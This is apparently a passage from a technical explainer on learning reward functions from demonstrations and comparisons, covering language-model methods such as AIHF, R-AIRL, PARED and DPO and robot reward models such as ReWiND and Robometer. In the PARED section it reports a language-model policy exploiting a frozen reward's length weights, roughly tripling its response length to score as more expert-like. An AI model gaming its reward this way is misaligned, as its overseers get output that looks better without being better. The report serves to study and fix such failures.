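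Potential shaping is also much less dangerous in text generation. If the potential is zero at the end of a response, shaping doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank. This stays true for a new policy because the dynamics never change.

Preference data don't determine how scores for responses to one prompt compare with scores for responses to another, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. If an answer to a history question scores 4 and an answer to a maths question scores 2, the history answer isn't necessarily better.

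Scores for single tokens are even less certain. AIRL's condition for separating reward from shaping does not hold for text, because each partial text has only one predecessor. Any way of dividing a response's total score among its tokens fits the demonstrations equally well.

The transfer problem is therefore mostly about new prompts and new policies. A reward model trained on chat may have to score a proof, or score responses in a style that its training data never contained. (If the language model can browse the web or run code, part of the dynamics is unknown again.)

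### Two kinds of data, one output

Suppose a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response is a short apology with a new deadline, and the other is "Just say you were busy". If a person prefers the apology, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from before, with one number per response:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

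A demonstration contains only the apology. IRL needs to know what a model would write under the current reward, and for language models that depends on a *reference model*. This is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning applied to text. Reinforcement learning then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The best policy has a simple form:

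π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

If the reference model writes the apology 20% of the time and the curt reply 80%, and β is 0.5, scoring the apology 1 higher than the curt reply multiplies the odds of an apology by e² ≈ 7.4 and raises its probability to 65%.

The gradient of the log-probability of a demonstration y is then

(1/β) × ( ∇r(x, y) − average of ∇r(x, y′) )

This is the maximum-entropy IRL gradient from before, with the average taken over responses y′ from π*.

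A language dataset often has only one expert response per prompt, which is a weakness for this method. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow" and the expert wrote "red" but the model wrote "green", the update lowers the score of "green" even though it is also correct. Such errors may partly cancel over many prompts, but they are the same kind of false label that Ibarz and colleagues had to guard against in Atari.

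### Learning the reward and policy together

Li and colleagues call their joint method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, each round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a response y′ to each prompt in a batch of demonstrations.
2. The algorithm updates the reward model to reduce the sum of two losses, −w₁ log σ(r(x, expert) − r(x, y′)) for the demonstrations and −w₂ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) for the comparisons.
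3. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO trains the policy on the new reward, with the KL penalty, and the next round begins.

Setting w₂ to zero gives IRL, and setting w₁ to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward model does not depend on the policy and only needs training once.

The 2024 algorithm uses the plain difference r(x, expert) − r(x, y′) for demonstrations, as the gradient above suggests. Zeng and colleagues put this difference inside log σ because it can otherwise grow without limit. Once the expert's response scores 3 higher than y′, the update is only 5% as large as the plain difference would give.

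This change brings back GAIL's problem of the reward going flat once the policy matches the expert, whereas the plain difference would leave the reward unchanged. The comparisons in the joint loss counteract this flattening, because the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset stay different however good the policy becomes.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, though this may not be the best solution. Two measures of the remaining error shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds.

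Their argument for joint training is easiest to see with one prompt, two possible answers, A and B, and β = 1. Suppose 80 of 100 demonstrations give answer A, but four of the five comparisons favour B. SFT learns odds of 4 to 1 for A. The preference reward then multiplies these by odds of 1 to 4, so the five comparisons cancel out the 100 demonstrations and the staged policy picks A 50% of the time. The joint method, if it weights every item equally, pools the counts and picks A 81 times out of 105, or 77%.

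This assumes that demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same choice probabilities. If experts write A 80% of the time and annotators prefer it 80% of the time, the joint policy also picks A 80% of the time, while the staged policy picks it 94% of the time. If A is the better answer, the staged policy is preferable.

### Do the demonstrations improve the reward?

Li and colleagues compared AIHF with RLHF on Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10,000 preferred chat responses as demonstrations. AIHF eventually scored higher, and with the 1-billion-parameter model, it also stayed closer to the starting policy. But the scores came from another learned reward model, which could share the weaknesses of the one used in training.

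Zeng and colleagues tested the reward itself more directly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one on preferences alone and one on preferences plus demonstrations, and measured how often each scored the better of two responses higher on the RewardBench benchmark. Adding demonstrations raised the average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about one percentage point.

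The rejected responses paired with the demonstrations came from the starting model, so this test shows the value of the extra data, not of alternating between training the reward and the policy. Most of the data came from language models rather than people. GPT-4 labelled the preferences, and another language model wrote the demonstrations.

Alternating does seem to help with demonstrations alone. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. SPIN learns from the same kind of pairs but has no separate reward network.

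| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 6.60 |

IRL and SPIN have similar results after the first round, and 80 questions are too few to distinguish them reliably. The difference is much larger after the second round, though one collapse isn't enough to show that SPIN is generally unstable.

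### R-AIRL: a reward for reasoning

Worked solutions are often easier to get than a program that checks reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which trains a language model to classify each token of a solution as part of good or bad reasoning.

If every expert solution counted as good and every policy solution as bad, the classifier could succeed by recognising the expert's writing style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore put text from both sources on both sides:

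| Good reasoning | Bad reasoning |
|---|---|
| The expert's solutions | The expert's solutions with errors inserted |
| The policy's solutions with the expert's final answer | The policy's solutions with a different final answer |

The reward is the classifier's logit. Despite the name, the classifier has no term for the policy's own probabilities, so in this respect it is closer to GAIL than to AIRL.

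The researchers tried scoring solutions at three granularities. The *sparse* version scores only the last token, the *interval* version every 15th token, and the *dense* version every token. In each case, the algorithm averages a solution's scores, compares the average with those of other solutions to the same problem, and gives every token in the solution the same credit. The dense version therefore gives the policy no information about which step to change.

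They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Averaged over the models, the percentages of correct answers on the first attempt were:

| | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.1 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 64.2 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 49.7 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Clinical questions (MedReason) | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 70.3 |

The sparse reward beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but outside school maths it led by 0.4 to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The maths result is also hard to interpret, because the comparison has no scores from before training and fine-tuning on human solutions may have made the models worse.

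The dense reward was unstable. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved only 38.4% of the maths problems with it, compared with 85.8% with the sparse reward. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to tokens the classifier gets wrong, and note that the learned reward can rise while the share of correct answers doesn't.

R-AIRL checks whether the policy's final answer matches the expert's, so on a maths problem the expert's answer serves as an answer key, although the R-AIRL paper describes the method as needing no external verifier. SFT never grades the policy's own attempts, so the comparison with SFT doesn't measure how much the reward network adds to the answer check.

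The finished reward can also be used to choose among sampled solutions. When it chose the best of 16, accuracy was higher than with a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The failed maths model gained the most, 17.4 points, but only reached 55.7%, far below a single attempt by the model trained on the sparse reward. With many samples, taking the most common answer also worked well, and weighting the votes by reward worked best overall.

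The reward can also help find mistakes. The researchers inserted one error into correct maths solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward. With the interval reward from Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, but chance would achieve 56% because the scoring blocks are so wide. The dense reward from the same model is more informative. Its largest drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against 12% by chance. The classifier was trained on expert solutions with inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

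### PARED: a reward people can read

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) take the opposite approach with PARED. Their reward depends on only eight features of a response: its helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model rates from 1 to 10; its length; and five numbers describing its topics. A logistic classifier with 44 weights and a constant uses these features, their squares and their pairwise products to separate expert responses from the policy's. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's probability that the response is the expert's.

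The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. Each audience had its own reward, and a single 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer both audiences. A language model compared its answers with those of the original Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
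|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0 |
| DPO, with the expert's responses as preferred | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Average of helpfulness and harmlessness as reward | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

PARED improved the model further after SFT, but it did not replace SFT. The third row is the most useful baseline because it uses the same ratings but takes their simple average instead of learning from demonstrations how to combine them. This baseline made the fine-tuned model worse. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, the simple average won 75.9% of comparisons after SFT and PARED won 61.8%, so the learned combination doesn't reliably beat maximising the average rating.

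With only 500 demonstrations, PARED won 64.6% of comparisons against the original model, while SFT won 57.9%. Wiliński and colleagues caution that they used a single judge, which may favour certain styles, and that no human wrote the demonstrations.

The readable weights helped explain how the policy exploited the reward. In one run, the researchers fitted the reward once and froze it. Its length weights were positive, so longer responses scored as more expert-like. The policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For the adult reward, the length and squared-length terms alone would multiply the odds of "expert" by about 10 over that range. Eventually the classifier rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the demonstrations.

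Refitting the reward to recent responses kept the average response length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. A frozen reward with length removed from its features reached 83.7%. Someone who had inspected the weights could therefore have fixed the problem without adversarial training.

### Small rewards and large ones

R-AIRL can in principle respond to any error that a language model can detect. PARED gives the same reward to any two responses with the same eight feature values, even if one contains a false claim that the rating model missed. PARED is therefore a poor choice for checking a proof but a reasonable one for adjusting tone or caution.

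PARED can fit its few weights to several hundred demonstrations, but it also needs a capable model to rate every response. The demonstration count leaves out the data used to train that model. R-AIRL needs no ratings, but its demonstrations must have final answers that software can compare. Neither method would suit a task such as writing a novel, where no short answer exists and eight features would leave out most of what matters.

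A small reward isn't necessarily harder to exploit. PARED's length loophole was easy to find because length is a named feature with its own weight. If the policy learned to write responses that fooled the rating model, the weight on helpfulness would still look sensible. A classifier with billions of weights has more possible loopholes, and people can't find them by reading individual weights. With R-AIRL, the practical warning sign is that the reward rises but the share of correct answers doesn't. Checking for this requires some problems with known answers.

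### Using the reward with a different policy

Ordinary RLHF resembles the relearning test, since engineers fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons and then use that model to train a policy. But the test is easier here than in control tasks, because the policy starts as a competent language model rather than a random network, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

For a while, reward-model benchmarks were poor predictors of how well policies would perform after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse trained policies.

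*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The best of the more than 100 models evaluated scored 84.1%, while guessing would score 25% on the four-way questions. The scores correlated strongly with how well a reward model picks the best of several responses.

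Malik and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can perform significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages of base models. A team training a Qwen policy might therefore do better to train a Qwen reward model with the data and settings of a high-scoring Llama reward model than to use the Llama reward model itself.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than selection does. Picking the best of 16 responses changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16 (about 1.8), and every candidate still comes from the original model. Reinforcement learning can change the policy enough that it produces text on which a reward model from another family may never have been trained to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

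The positive results on transfer fit this explanation. Fanconi and colleagues used reward models built on Llama and Qwen3 to choose among solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, including on subjects the reward models had not been trained on. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by up to 13 points. But the reward models were only used to select solutions, so these results don't show that the same rewards could train a Qwen2.5 policy.

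*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to a training test. The researchers refined a reward model on responses from a Llama policy and then used it to train a Mistral policy. The Mistral policy scored up to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval-2, a chat benchmark, than it did when trained with the unrefined reward model, so the improvement was not specific to the Llama policy. The experiment used a single round of DPO, in which the reward model only labels pairs of responses. The researchers also didn't compare the refined model with a reward model from Mistral's own family, so their result doesn't contradict Malik and colleagues.

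Wiliński and colleagues fitted a new reward for each of PARED's experiments on Gemma and on a second dataset, so those results are evidence about reusing the method, not the reward's weights. The final reward from their main experiment would also have been a poor one to reuse. After refitting, it barely distinguished the policy's responses from the expert's, and it might give little guidance to a new policy with different faults.

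Before reusing a reward model on new kinds of text, a team can quickly test it by rewording or translating both responses in a comparison and checking that the ranking stays the same. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) applied this test to reward models built on six language models and trained on chat comparisons. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers also tested the reward models on maths and code. For a new policy, the team should add comparisons between that policy's own responses, including some from late in training, when it has moved furthest from its starting point.

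## How do robot reward models combine demonstrations with comparisons?

A robot reward model can use successful demonstrations to learn how far along a task is, and comparisons to learn which attempts are better. In Robometer, a 2026 model trained on about a million videos, software generates nearly all the comparisons. These comparisons made the model much better at scoring failed attempts below successful ones.

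### From one network per task to one for many

Most of the reward networks described so far cover a single task, so an engineer who wants the coffee arm to fold towels has to collect new demonstrations or comparisons and train another network. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward network that takes a video and a written instruction. They collected about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, after which a new task needed only a new instruction.

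The instruction matters because one image can represent different amounts of progress in different tasks, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out. A cup in mid-air means success if the instruction is "lift the cup", but not if it is "put the cup on the shelf".

Later models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images and text together. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the pretraining matters by replacing its VLM with an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, which has a much smaller pretrained base. Trained on the same million videos, the replacement ranked attempts by unfamiliar robots no better than chance.

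### Progress labels

In a successful demonstration of T frames, the usual target for frame t is

progress = t / T

ReWiND labels each frame of a demonstration with the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so the frame at four seconds in a ten-second delivery gets 0.4. These labels need no human annotation. ReWiND trains its network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the label. It also trains the network on videos of the wrong task, with every frame labelled zero.

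Progress is closer to a value function than to a reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the task is done at step T. The demonstrator's remaining return at step t is then −(T − t), and dividing it by T and adding 1 gives the progress, t/T. A progress network therefore learns something like AIRL's h, which depends on the dynamics, rather than the reward term g.

The labels assume that a demonstration ends when the task does, but operators often keep recording while the arm returns to its resting position. Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each data source and typically set the end of the task at 80% to 95% of the recording.

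The labels also rise steadily even when the demonstrator makes no progress, such as while spending three seconds missing a hole with a plug. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) proposes linking the demonstration frames in a graph and measuring the shortest path from each frame to the goal. A detour that leads back to the same position then adds no progress.

Failed attempts are harder to label because the fraction of time elapsed doesn't measure progress. *Event2Reward* (2026) warns that a model trained on time-based labels may predict rising progress while the robot stalls or undoes its work. *Grana* (2026) gives an example from an assembly task with nine parts. The robot loses a screw, picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. The training target stays at 6/9 during these 19 seconds and reaches 7/9 only when the screw is in.

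Building such a target requires finding where the failure and the recovery begin. Comparing runs requires much less information, because a run that inserts the screw is better than one that loses it, whatever the right progress value for the lost screw is.

### Failures made from successful videos

ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing a demonstration up to a random frame and then running it backwards for a random number of frames. For example, a robot that has grasped a cup appears to let go of it. If a ten-frame video plays to frame 6 and rewinds to frame 3, the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3.

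In the Meta-World simulator, Zhang and colleagues checked whether average rewards ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts correctly. Rewinding raised the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.82. Policies trained with ReWiND's reward reached a 79% success rate on eight unseen tasks, about twice that of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person also told the robot when it had succeeded, so this improvement did not come from the learned reward alone.

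Rewinding a demonstration produces examples of lost progress along the demonstrated path, such as a cup returning upright to its starting place. It misses failures that leave the path, such as the cup spilling on the table.

*RoboReward* (2026) describes two VLMs, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that score an attempt from 1 to 5. Another VLM creates failures by writing instructions that a successful video doesn't satisfy, so a video of a robot shelving a cup becomes a failed attempt to shelve a bowl. Both ReWiND and RoboReward need a number for every constructed failure, and neither uses a comparison loss.

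### How Robometer works

Robometer builds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen VLM. Its input is an instruction and either one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames. Using the same number of frames for every video keeps the network from treating length as a sign of quality. There are three outputs:

- *Progress*, for every frame of the first video. The network gives probabilities for ten levels between 0 and 1, and their average is the reward.
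- *Success*, the probability at each frame that the task is complete.
- *Preference*, the probability that the first video does the task better than the second. The network produces this only when it has two videos.

The progress and success outputs for a frame depend only on that frame and earlier ones, so they can be used while the robot is still moving. The preference output depends on both complete videos.

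Training minimises the sum of three cross-entropy losses, one per output:

loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

Doubling the weight of either the preference loss or the progress loss gave worse results in simulation.

The preference output is a separate classifier, not the difference between two total rewards as in the Bradley–Terry model. A comparison therefore changes the reward only through the layers that the outputs share, and training does not require the preferred video to get higher progress. Even so, Liang and colleagues found that the final rewards ranked attempts better with this design than with a Bradley–Terry version that scored each video separately. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.64 for the classifier version and 0.33 for the Bradley–Terry version. They attribute the difference to the network's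 ability to relate frames in one video directly to frames in the other.

### Comparisons without annotators

The software makes pairs in three ways:

1. *Different quality.* It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different scores for partial completion.
2. *Different tasks.* It pairs a video that matches the instruction with one that doesn't. The mismatched video also gets a progress target of zero.
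3. *Rewinding.* It pairs a forward clip with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards. The backward part gets falling progress targets.

An ordinary failed attempt gets no progress target and contributes only through the comparison. (In one dataset, people had scored how much of the task each attempt completed.) Most of these "preferences" are therefore pairs built from success labels, matching instructions and the direction of time. Nobody has judged whether one successful delivery was more careful than another.

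Comparisons also make some successful demonstrations usable. The Galaxea dataset has 108,118 trajectories, but the recordings stop at such varied points that progress labels would be unreliable, so Liang and colleagues used it only for comparisons.

The full training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, plus human videos. About 140,000 of them come from datasets that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Training took two days on four GPUs and ran for 6,500 steps, with 64 pairs of videos per step. That adds up to at most 832,000 videos, so the network never trained on at least a fifth of the collection.

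### What the comparison loss adds

Liang and colleagues trained one version on progress alone, one with the comparison loss added, and one with failed attempts added as well. They tested each on simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark and on new recordings from three universities. The recordings covered six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six were not in RBM-1M.

| Training | Kendall's τ, simulation | Kendall's τ, new recordings | Success–failure gap, new recordings |
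|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The gap is the difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, the τ values for the new recordings mean that the reward ordered 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly.

All three versions followed successful videos about equally well, with correlations between reward and elapsed time of 0.93 to 0.95 in the new recordings. A test using only successful videos would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

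The second row is the most interesting for shared reward networks because its comparisons came from demonstrations, without failed attempts. But if the progress-only version trained without rewound and mismatched videos, some of the gain came from those videos rather than the training loss. Removing rewinding from the full model lowered τ on the new recordings from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing the pairs with suboptimal attempts lowered it only to 0.59.

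The 0.92 in simulation probably overstates the model's performance, because the failures in training and testing were generated the same way, by adding random noise to successful actions.

### Policies trained on Robometer's reward

For these experiments, Liang and colleagues froze Robometer and used it on tasks and scenes outside its training data. This is a kind of relearning test, and it is hard in one respect, because no sampler had been trained on the task beforehand. But the online experiments started from π₀, a pretrained robot policy. They kept its weights frozen and used reinforcement learning only to choose the noise from which π₀ generates its actions. Like the KL penalty for language models, this limits how far the policy can move into unfamiliar behaviour.

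In the first task, the robot had to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to a table. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, success rose from 20% to 85% (17 of 20 trials) with Robometer and to 55% (11 of 20) with RoboReward. In a two-stage task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward didn't improve it.

Much of the difference came from detecting success, which ended the episode or started the next stage. During training, RoboReward gave its top score to 45 failed attempts and only six successful ones. The corn often landed near the pot instead of in it, and RoboReward frequently counted this as a success. Robometer's success output recognised 18 successes with no false alarms.

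Progress is never negative, so using it directly as a reward can encourage stalling, as GAIL's reward does. The researchers therefore subtracted 1 from the reward at every step before success. Hovering at a progress of 0.9 for 100 steps then gives a total reward of -10 instead of 90. ReWiND uses progress directly and adds a bonus for success, which must be large enough to outweigh the reward for waiting.

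Robometer also helped in offline reinforcement learning on a small robot arm absent from its training data, where success rates with it averaged 2.4 times those with the best alternative. It was less dependable as a failure detector. On 100 robot runs, it caught 77% of failures on average across tasks, but also flagged 30% of successful runs.

### Dream2Reward: scoring the movement

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress is ambiguous once a robot leaves the demonstrated path. For example, an object dropped close to the goal can make the image look like a late stage of the task. The paper's model trains only on successful demonstrations and scores each movement instead.

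It works in four steps:

1. A frozen image encoder turns each frame into a long list of numbers, called a latent vector.
2. From four earlier frames and the instruction, a second network predicts the latent vector half a second later in a successful run. Subtracting the current vector gives the expected change, v.
3. The robot moves, and the same subtraction on the real frames gives the actual change, u.
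4. The reward compares the direction and size of u and v.

The size agreement is m = exp(−|log(‖u‖/‖v‖)|), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if the changes are equally large and 0.5 if one is twice the other. The reward is

cos(u, v) × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

The value of cos(u, v) is 1 when u and v point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A movement that matches the prediction exactly scores 1, and a movement of the predicted size in the opposite direction scores −1. A robot that stands still when it should move scores about −0.3, however close it is to the goal.

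This handles stalls and drops without any failed examples, but the reward doesn't give a higher score for improving on the demonstrations. If the robot moves in the right direction but produces twice the expected change, it scores 1 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, even if going faster is safe. A comparison could rank the faster run higher.

### Which results are comparable?

The four methods have no common benchmark, but some of the papers share tests. A dash means that the test didn't include the method.

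| Test | Robometer | RoboReward | ReWiND | Dream2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking attempts in the new recordings (τ) | 0.64 | 0.50 (4B), 0.47 (8B) | 0.01 | – |
| Average error on RoboRewardBench, 1–5 scale (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.85 (4B), 0.67 (8B) | – | – |
| Separating successes from failures on 400 real runs (AUC) | 0.93 | – | – | 0.95 |
| Policy success on four real tasks, offline training | 28% | – | – | 34.5% |

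Liang and colleagues ran the first two tests. The ranking result understates ReWiND's ability because ReWiND needs demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. Without them, its rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18 in Zhang and colleagues' Meta-World test. Robometer outperformed RoboReward partly because it had a larger dataset. When trained only on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55 for ranking.

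That smaller-data version, which is also the one in the second row, beat the RoboReward model of the same size but lost to the one with 8 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger models' better results on this benchmark to its five-point labels and its scoring of only the final frame. *RoboReward* reports that higher offline accuracy led to better policies, but the false alarms from its 4-billion-parameter model in the bowl task show how damaging the remaining errors can be.

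The last two tests come from the Dream2Reward paper itself. AUC is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so 0.95 and 0.93 are close. The AUC test is also confounded, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot policy. A model could do well partly by recognising how people move the robot. The policy results avoid this problem. Dream2Reward led in all four tasks, with 69 successes in 200 trials against 56, but a total difference of this size could still be chance.

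Both papers also trained policies on the same two LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Dream2Reward quoted Robometer's published result instead of running Robometer in its own setup, so the learning curves aren't directly comparable.

*Event2Reward* may already outperform Robometer on precise tasks. It adds "progress relations" to the time-based labels. With 30 minutes of training on real robots, its average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0%, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three other manipulation tasks, it was 90.0%, compared with 81.7%.

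### When going back is right

Making coffee requires a robot to insert a pod, close a lid and place a cup, so it sometimes has to move away from the machine. Robometer's predicted progress stalled or occasionally fell during such a run when the instruction was brief, but rose throughout when Liang and colleagues wrote out the steps. This is a single example, but it suggests that users should spell out any step that might look like moving away from the goal.

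Tasks that end where they began are harder for Robometer. Suppose the robot has to take a cup off a shelf, wipe the shelf and put the cup back. Putting the cup back looks much like taking it off in reverse, and the training data labels rewound video as lost progress. Only the frames of wiping show the difference, and Robometer uses just eight frames for the whole run. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its memory of key events in long tasks.

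A robot arm may also need to retreat in a task that normally moves forward, for example to back away and regrasp a screw. Progress falls for a while and then recovers. In the offline experiments, Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a reward 30 steps away only 4% of its full weight. An agent trained with that discount factor may avoid a useful retreat because the later gains count for so little.

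Engineers could reduce this risk by using progress as a potential and keeping success as the reward. Mistakes in the progress estimate could then slow learning, but under the 1999 shaping result they would not change which policy is best, as long as success detection is correct. Robometer's online experiments and ReWiND add progress directly to the reward, so mistakes in the estimate can change the best policy.

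Even perfect progress estimates don't capture how the robot does the task. A delivery that passes over a laptop and one that goes around it both end with a progress score of 1. People could show which route they prefer by comparing two successful runs, and Robometer can take both videos as input. But its preference loss trains a different output from the progress score that rewards the policy, so an engineer would need to check that the comparisons had changed that score too.

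## When can the separate reward network be left out?

An engineer can leave out the separate reward network when the goal is a single policy for the same environment, or the same kind of text, that the feedback came from. A value function or a language model's own probabilities can then serve as an implicit reward, and the resulting policies are often about as good as those trained with a separate network. Implicit rewards are harder to reuse, however. Those derived from language models rank reworded answers less accurately than a separate reward model does, and those derived from value functions can be wrong when the environment's dynamics change.

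Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, argue against training a separate reward network. Preference-based systems can end up training four networks: a policy, two that estimate value, and a reward network. Errors in the reward spread to the value estimates and from there to the policy. The reward network also needs its own size, learning rate and stopping point. Hejna and Sadigh found that training it for too few or too many steps hurt the policy, and finding the right number usually requires extra comparisons for validation.

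### The reward inside a value function

Q(s, a) and V(s) are again the expected returns from an action and from a state, but for a fixed policy instead of the best one. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Moving one term across gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

If the policy and the dynamics stay the same, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so learning both is redundant.

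In the earlier task with a reward of −1 per step and a goal 5 steps away, the optimal Q-value of a step towards the goal is −5, and the next state's value is −4. The difference is −1, the true reward. For a step away, the values are −7 and −6, so the difference is again −1. Subtracting the *current* state's value, −5, would give the advantages, 0 and −2.

### Inverse Preference Learning

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) writes the reward in the Bradley–Terry model as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), so a clip's score is the sum of this expression over its steps. The comparison loss then trains the Q-network directly. The algorithm alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and updating V towards the value of a better policy. At the end, it extracts the policy from Q and V.

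Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and this matters more here than in ordinary preference learning. With γ = 0.99 and a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every Q-value, so Q could keep growing without improving any prediction. IPL therefore penalises the squared implicit reward, with a weight λ. Without the penalty, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 74 to 10.

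Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL finds the optimal policy for the penalised reward if the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges and the loss has a single minimum. Like most preference-learning code, IPL assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, not regret.

The IPL paper's experiments used eight sets of stored data from two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, and comparisons made by people. The averages below are calculated from the paper's published scores on all eight. The Preference Transformer is a larger reward network that takes whole clips into account, and its scores come from an earlier paper.

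| | Average score | Average standard deviation between runs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward network | 83.7 | 8.2 | 348,426 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 9.1 | 2,942,218 |
| IPL | 79.2 | 4.8 | 278,537 |

IPL matched the Preference Transformer with less than a tenth of the parameters, but it used only 20% fewer than an ordinary reward network, which had a higher average score. Most of that lead came from one dataset, where the ordinary network scored 103 and IPL scored 75. The reduction mattered more in tiny systems. With about 14,000 parameters in total, IPL outperformed a system with a separate reward network, which needed more than twice as many parameters to match it.

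IPL didn't clearly need less feedback than an ordinary reward network. On five Meta-World tasks with simulated answers, IPL's average score was 41 with 500 comparisons, while the reward network's was 44. With 4,000 comparisons, IPL scored 63 and the reward network 60. Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL can be less stable than training on a fixed reward, because its implicit reward changes whenever the policy does.

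### DPO's log-ratio reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same for language models. With a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. An engineer can therefore put the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on stored comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

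In the earlier example, the reference model wrote the apology 20% of the time, the trained policy wrote it 65% of the time, and β was 0.5. The log-ratio reward is 0.59 for the apology and −0.41 for the curt reply, which recovers the original gap of 1.

The derivation assumes Bradley–Terry choices and a policy that is optimal under the KL penalty. DPO policies can generalise to new inputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the news dataset's own summaries 36% of the time, and the PPO model's 26% of the time.

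### Rewards recovered from fine-tuning

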